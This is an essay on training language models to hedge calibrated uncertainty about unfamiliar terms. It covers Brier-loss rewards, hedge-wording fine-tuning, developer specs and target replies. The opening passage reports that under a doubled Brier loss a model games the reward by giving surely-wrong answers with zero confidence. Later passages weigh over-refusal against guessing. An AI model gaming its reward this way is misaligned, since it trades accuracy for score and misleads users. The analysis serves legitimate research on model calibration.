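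A heavier penalty for poor calibration can make a model less accurate. If a developer doubles the Brier loss, an honest answer with probability *p* of being correct gets an average reward of 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is below 0.5. The model then gets a higher reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, with a confidence of 0. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model this way, its accuracy on the hardest document questions fell from 21.0% to 9.6%. With the Brier loss as the only reward, accuracy fell almost to zero. Sometimes the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

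"Unknown" is a good reply to a question about an invented conference, but a bad one to a question about a rare disease that the model has partly learned about. Tan and colleagues leave open whether developers should train a model to say "not enough information" with full confidence or to speculate with almost no confidence. For unfamiliar terms, the choice should depend on the type of claim: the model should speculate about what a term means, but say "not enough information" when asked for a date.

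Training for that difference requires a separate reward for each claim. Tan and colleagues mention a method that comes close by attaching a confidence to every sentence. The grader may not know the term either. Kang and colleagues found that models used as graders also guess blindly about unfamiliar material. They trained graders to avoid overestimating because scores that were too high did more harm than scores that were too low.

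### Training the wording

Developers can also train a model's hedges directly. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question and took the level of agreement among them as the model's confidence. They used a table to convert that confidence into words, such as "likely" for a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70 and "very likely" between 0.80 and 0.90. Another model worked the hedge into the answer, and they fine-tuned the original model on the hedged answers. The method doesn't require knowing the right answers.

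Faithfulness, the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence, rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79 in three models. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points in the one model where it was measured.

The low end of the table works badly for invented facts. If a model names ten different years for the first stew skillet, each has a confidence of 0, and the table's wording for 0 is "impossible". But a model with no information about the year has no grounds for ruling one out. Even a milder hedge can be unhelpful. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, one trained model replied that it was unlikely to have been Bryan Elsley, which doesn't answer the question.

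High agreement among a model's answers can also cause problems. All ten answers might agree that a stew skillet is for cooking stew, so the trained model would call this "certain", as if the phrase had an established meaning. Such agreement is good evidence that the interpretation is a natural one, but not that anyone uses the term. The training examples should therefore hedge a term's meaning and its existence separately, and leave out any fact on which the answers vary widely.

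### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, organises its guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An update in August had already clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The question "When was levamisole dermatitis discovered?" has such a premise.

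Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) directly in training its Claude models. *Model Integrity and Character* quotes two of its standards for honesty: Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and its uncertainty should be calibrated to evidence and sound reasoning. A summary, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, quotes the statement that excessive caution is just as real a risk as harm or dishonesty.

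Together, Anthropic's standards support giving a hedged reading of "stew skillet" and leaving out the year. OpenAI's wording on uncertainty supports the same response. Both companies also leave a lot to judgment, and hard cases need worked examples. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

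The documents also do not show how the models behave. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of the specification and that it is exploring new training methods. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contained a similar warning about its models at the time.

### Four target replies

The replies below are suggestions for the four situations, in each case for a model that does not recognise the term and cannot search:

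| The user asks | Target reply | States | Hedges | Withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What berloque dermatitis is and when doctors first described it (a rare real term) | "I don't recognise this term, though it may be a real condition. Dermatitis is skin inflammation, so it is probably a kind of that. I can't tell what 'berloque' adds, or when anyone first described it." | That the model doesn't recognise the term; what "dermatitis" means | That the condition exists; that it is a skin inflammation | The cause and the date |
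| How to clean a stew skillet (the user's coinage) | "I assume you mean the skillet you cook stew in. If it's cast iron, scrub it with hot water, dry it straight away and rub in a little oil." | How to clean cast iron | Which pan the user means; what it is made of | Whether anyone else uses the name |
| Where Methods in Intelligent Human first met (a non-existent conference) | "I don't know of a conference with this name, so I can't say where it first met. A word may be missing from the end. Where did you see it?" | That the model doesn't know of the conference | That the name is incomplete | Whether it exists; the city |
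| What "gmtomflxri" means (a meaningless string) | "I can't work out a meaning for this. Is it a typo, or a code from a document?" | That the model has no reading | Nothing | Any meaning or history |

The first and third replies begin similarly because the model can't tell which situation it is in. "I don't recognise this term" is true whether the term is real or invented. A trainer who knows that the conference is invented should still avoid "There is no such conference" as the target. If the lesson from Kang and colleagues holds, the reply that a trainer attaches to unfamiliar terms becomes the default for all of them, and the model could then tell somebody with berloque dermatitis that the condition doesn't exist. A model with a search tool should use it before giving either reply.

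The reply about the skillet doesn't mention that the term is unfamiliar, because the cook isn't asking about the term. If the cook asked whether other people call it that, the model should say it doesn't know.

These targets are harder to learn than a fixed "I don't know" because the right interpretation depends on the words in each term. But the model already knows the word "dermatitis", and the methods above teach parts of the skill. A developer could sample several interpretations of each unfamiliar term, keep those that most samples share, and have people check them. The training set would also need many terms that the model knows well, paired with plain answers, so that it doesn't learn to begin every reply with a disclaimer. This method would need testing on rare real terms before anyone relied on it.

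### When to refuse outright

In medicine, there is a good case for a plainer refusal, such as "I can't confirm that this is a recognised condition, so I won't guess what it is." Old medical names can mislead (ringworm is a fungal infection). A guess also makes an invented disease such as neurocadmiumatosis easier to believe in, and a patient who reads the guess at home may have no way to check it.

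Yona and colleagues would probably disagree. They argue that people trust a doctor who reliably separates diagnoses from hypotheses, even though no doctor knows everything, and that a model could earn trust in the same way. Their argument is fair when the hypothesis rests on symptoms or test results, but much weaker when the only evidence is the name of the disease. Refusing has drawbacks too, because people with rare conditions are the most likely to use terms that a model doesn't recognise. A model that refuses should therefore offer a way forward, such as searching or asking for the exact spelling. *KARL* (2026) describes MASH, a method that trains models to look for outside information when they are unsure and treats an attempted search as an abstention.

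Simply refusing to guess what a term means makes far less sense when people coin terms as they work. A programmer may call part of a program the "retry bucket", and a novelist may need a menu for a "moon tavern". They know these phrases are new and would notice a wrong reading immediately because they decide what the phrases mean. They can fix a bad guess with one correction, but if the model refuses to guess, they have to define every phrase before it can help.

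The best test for whether a model should guess what a term means is whether someone in the conversation could catch a mistake. The subject doesn't always determine this. A nurse who asks a model to tidy up notes about "the Tuesday dressing" is working in medicine, but knows exactly which dressing that is and could correct a wrong guess.
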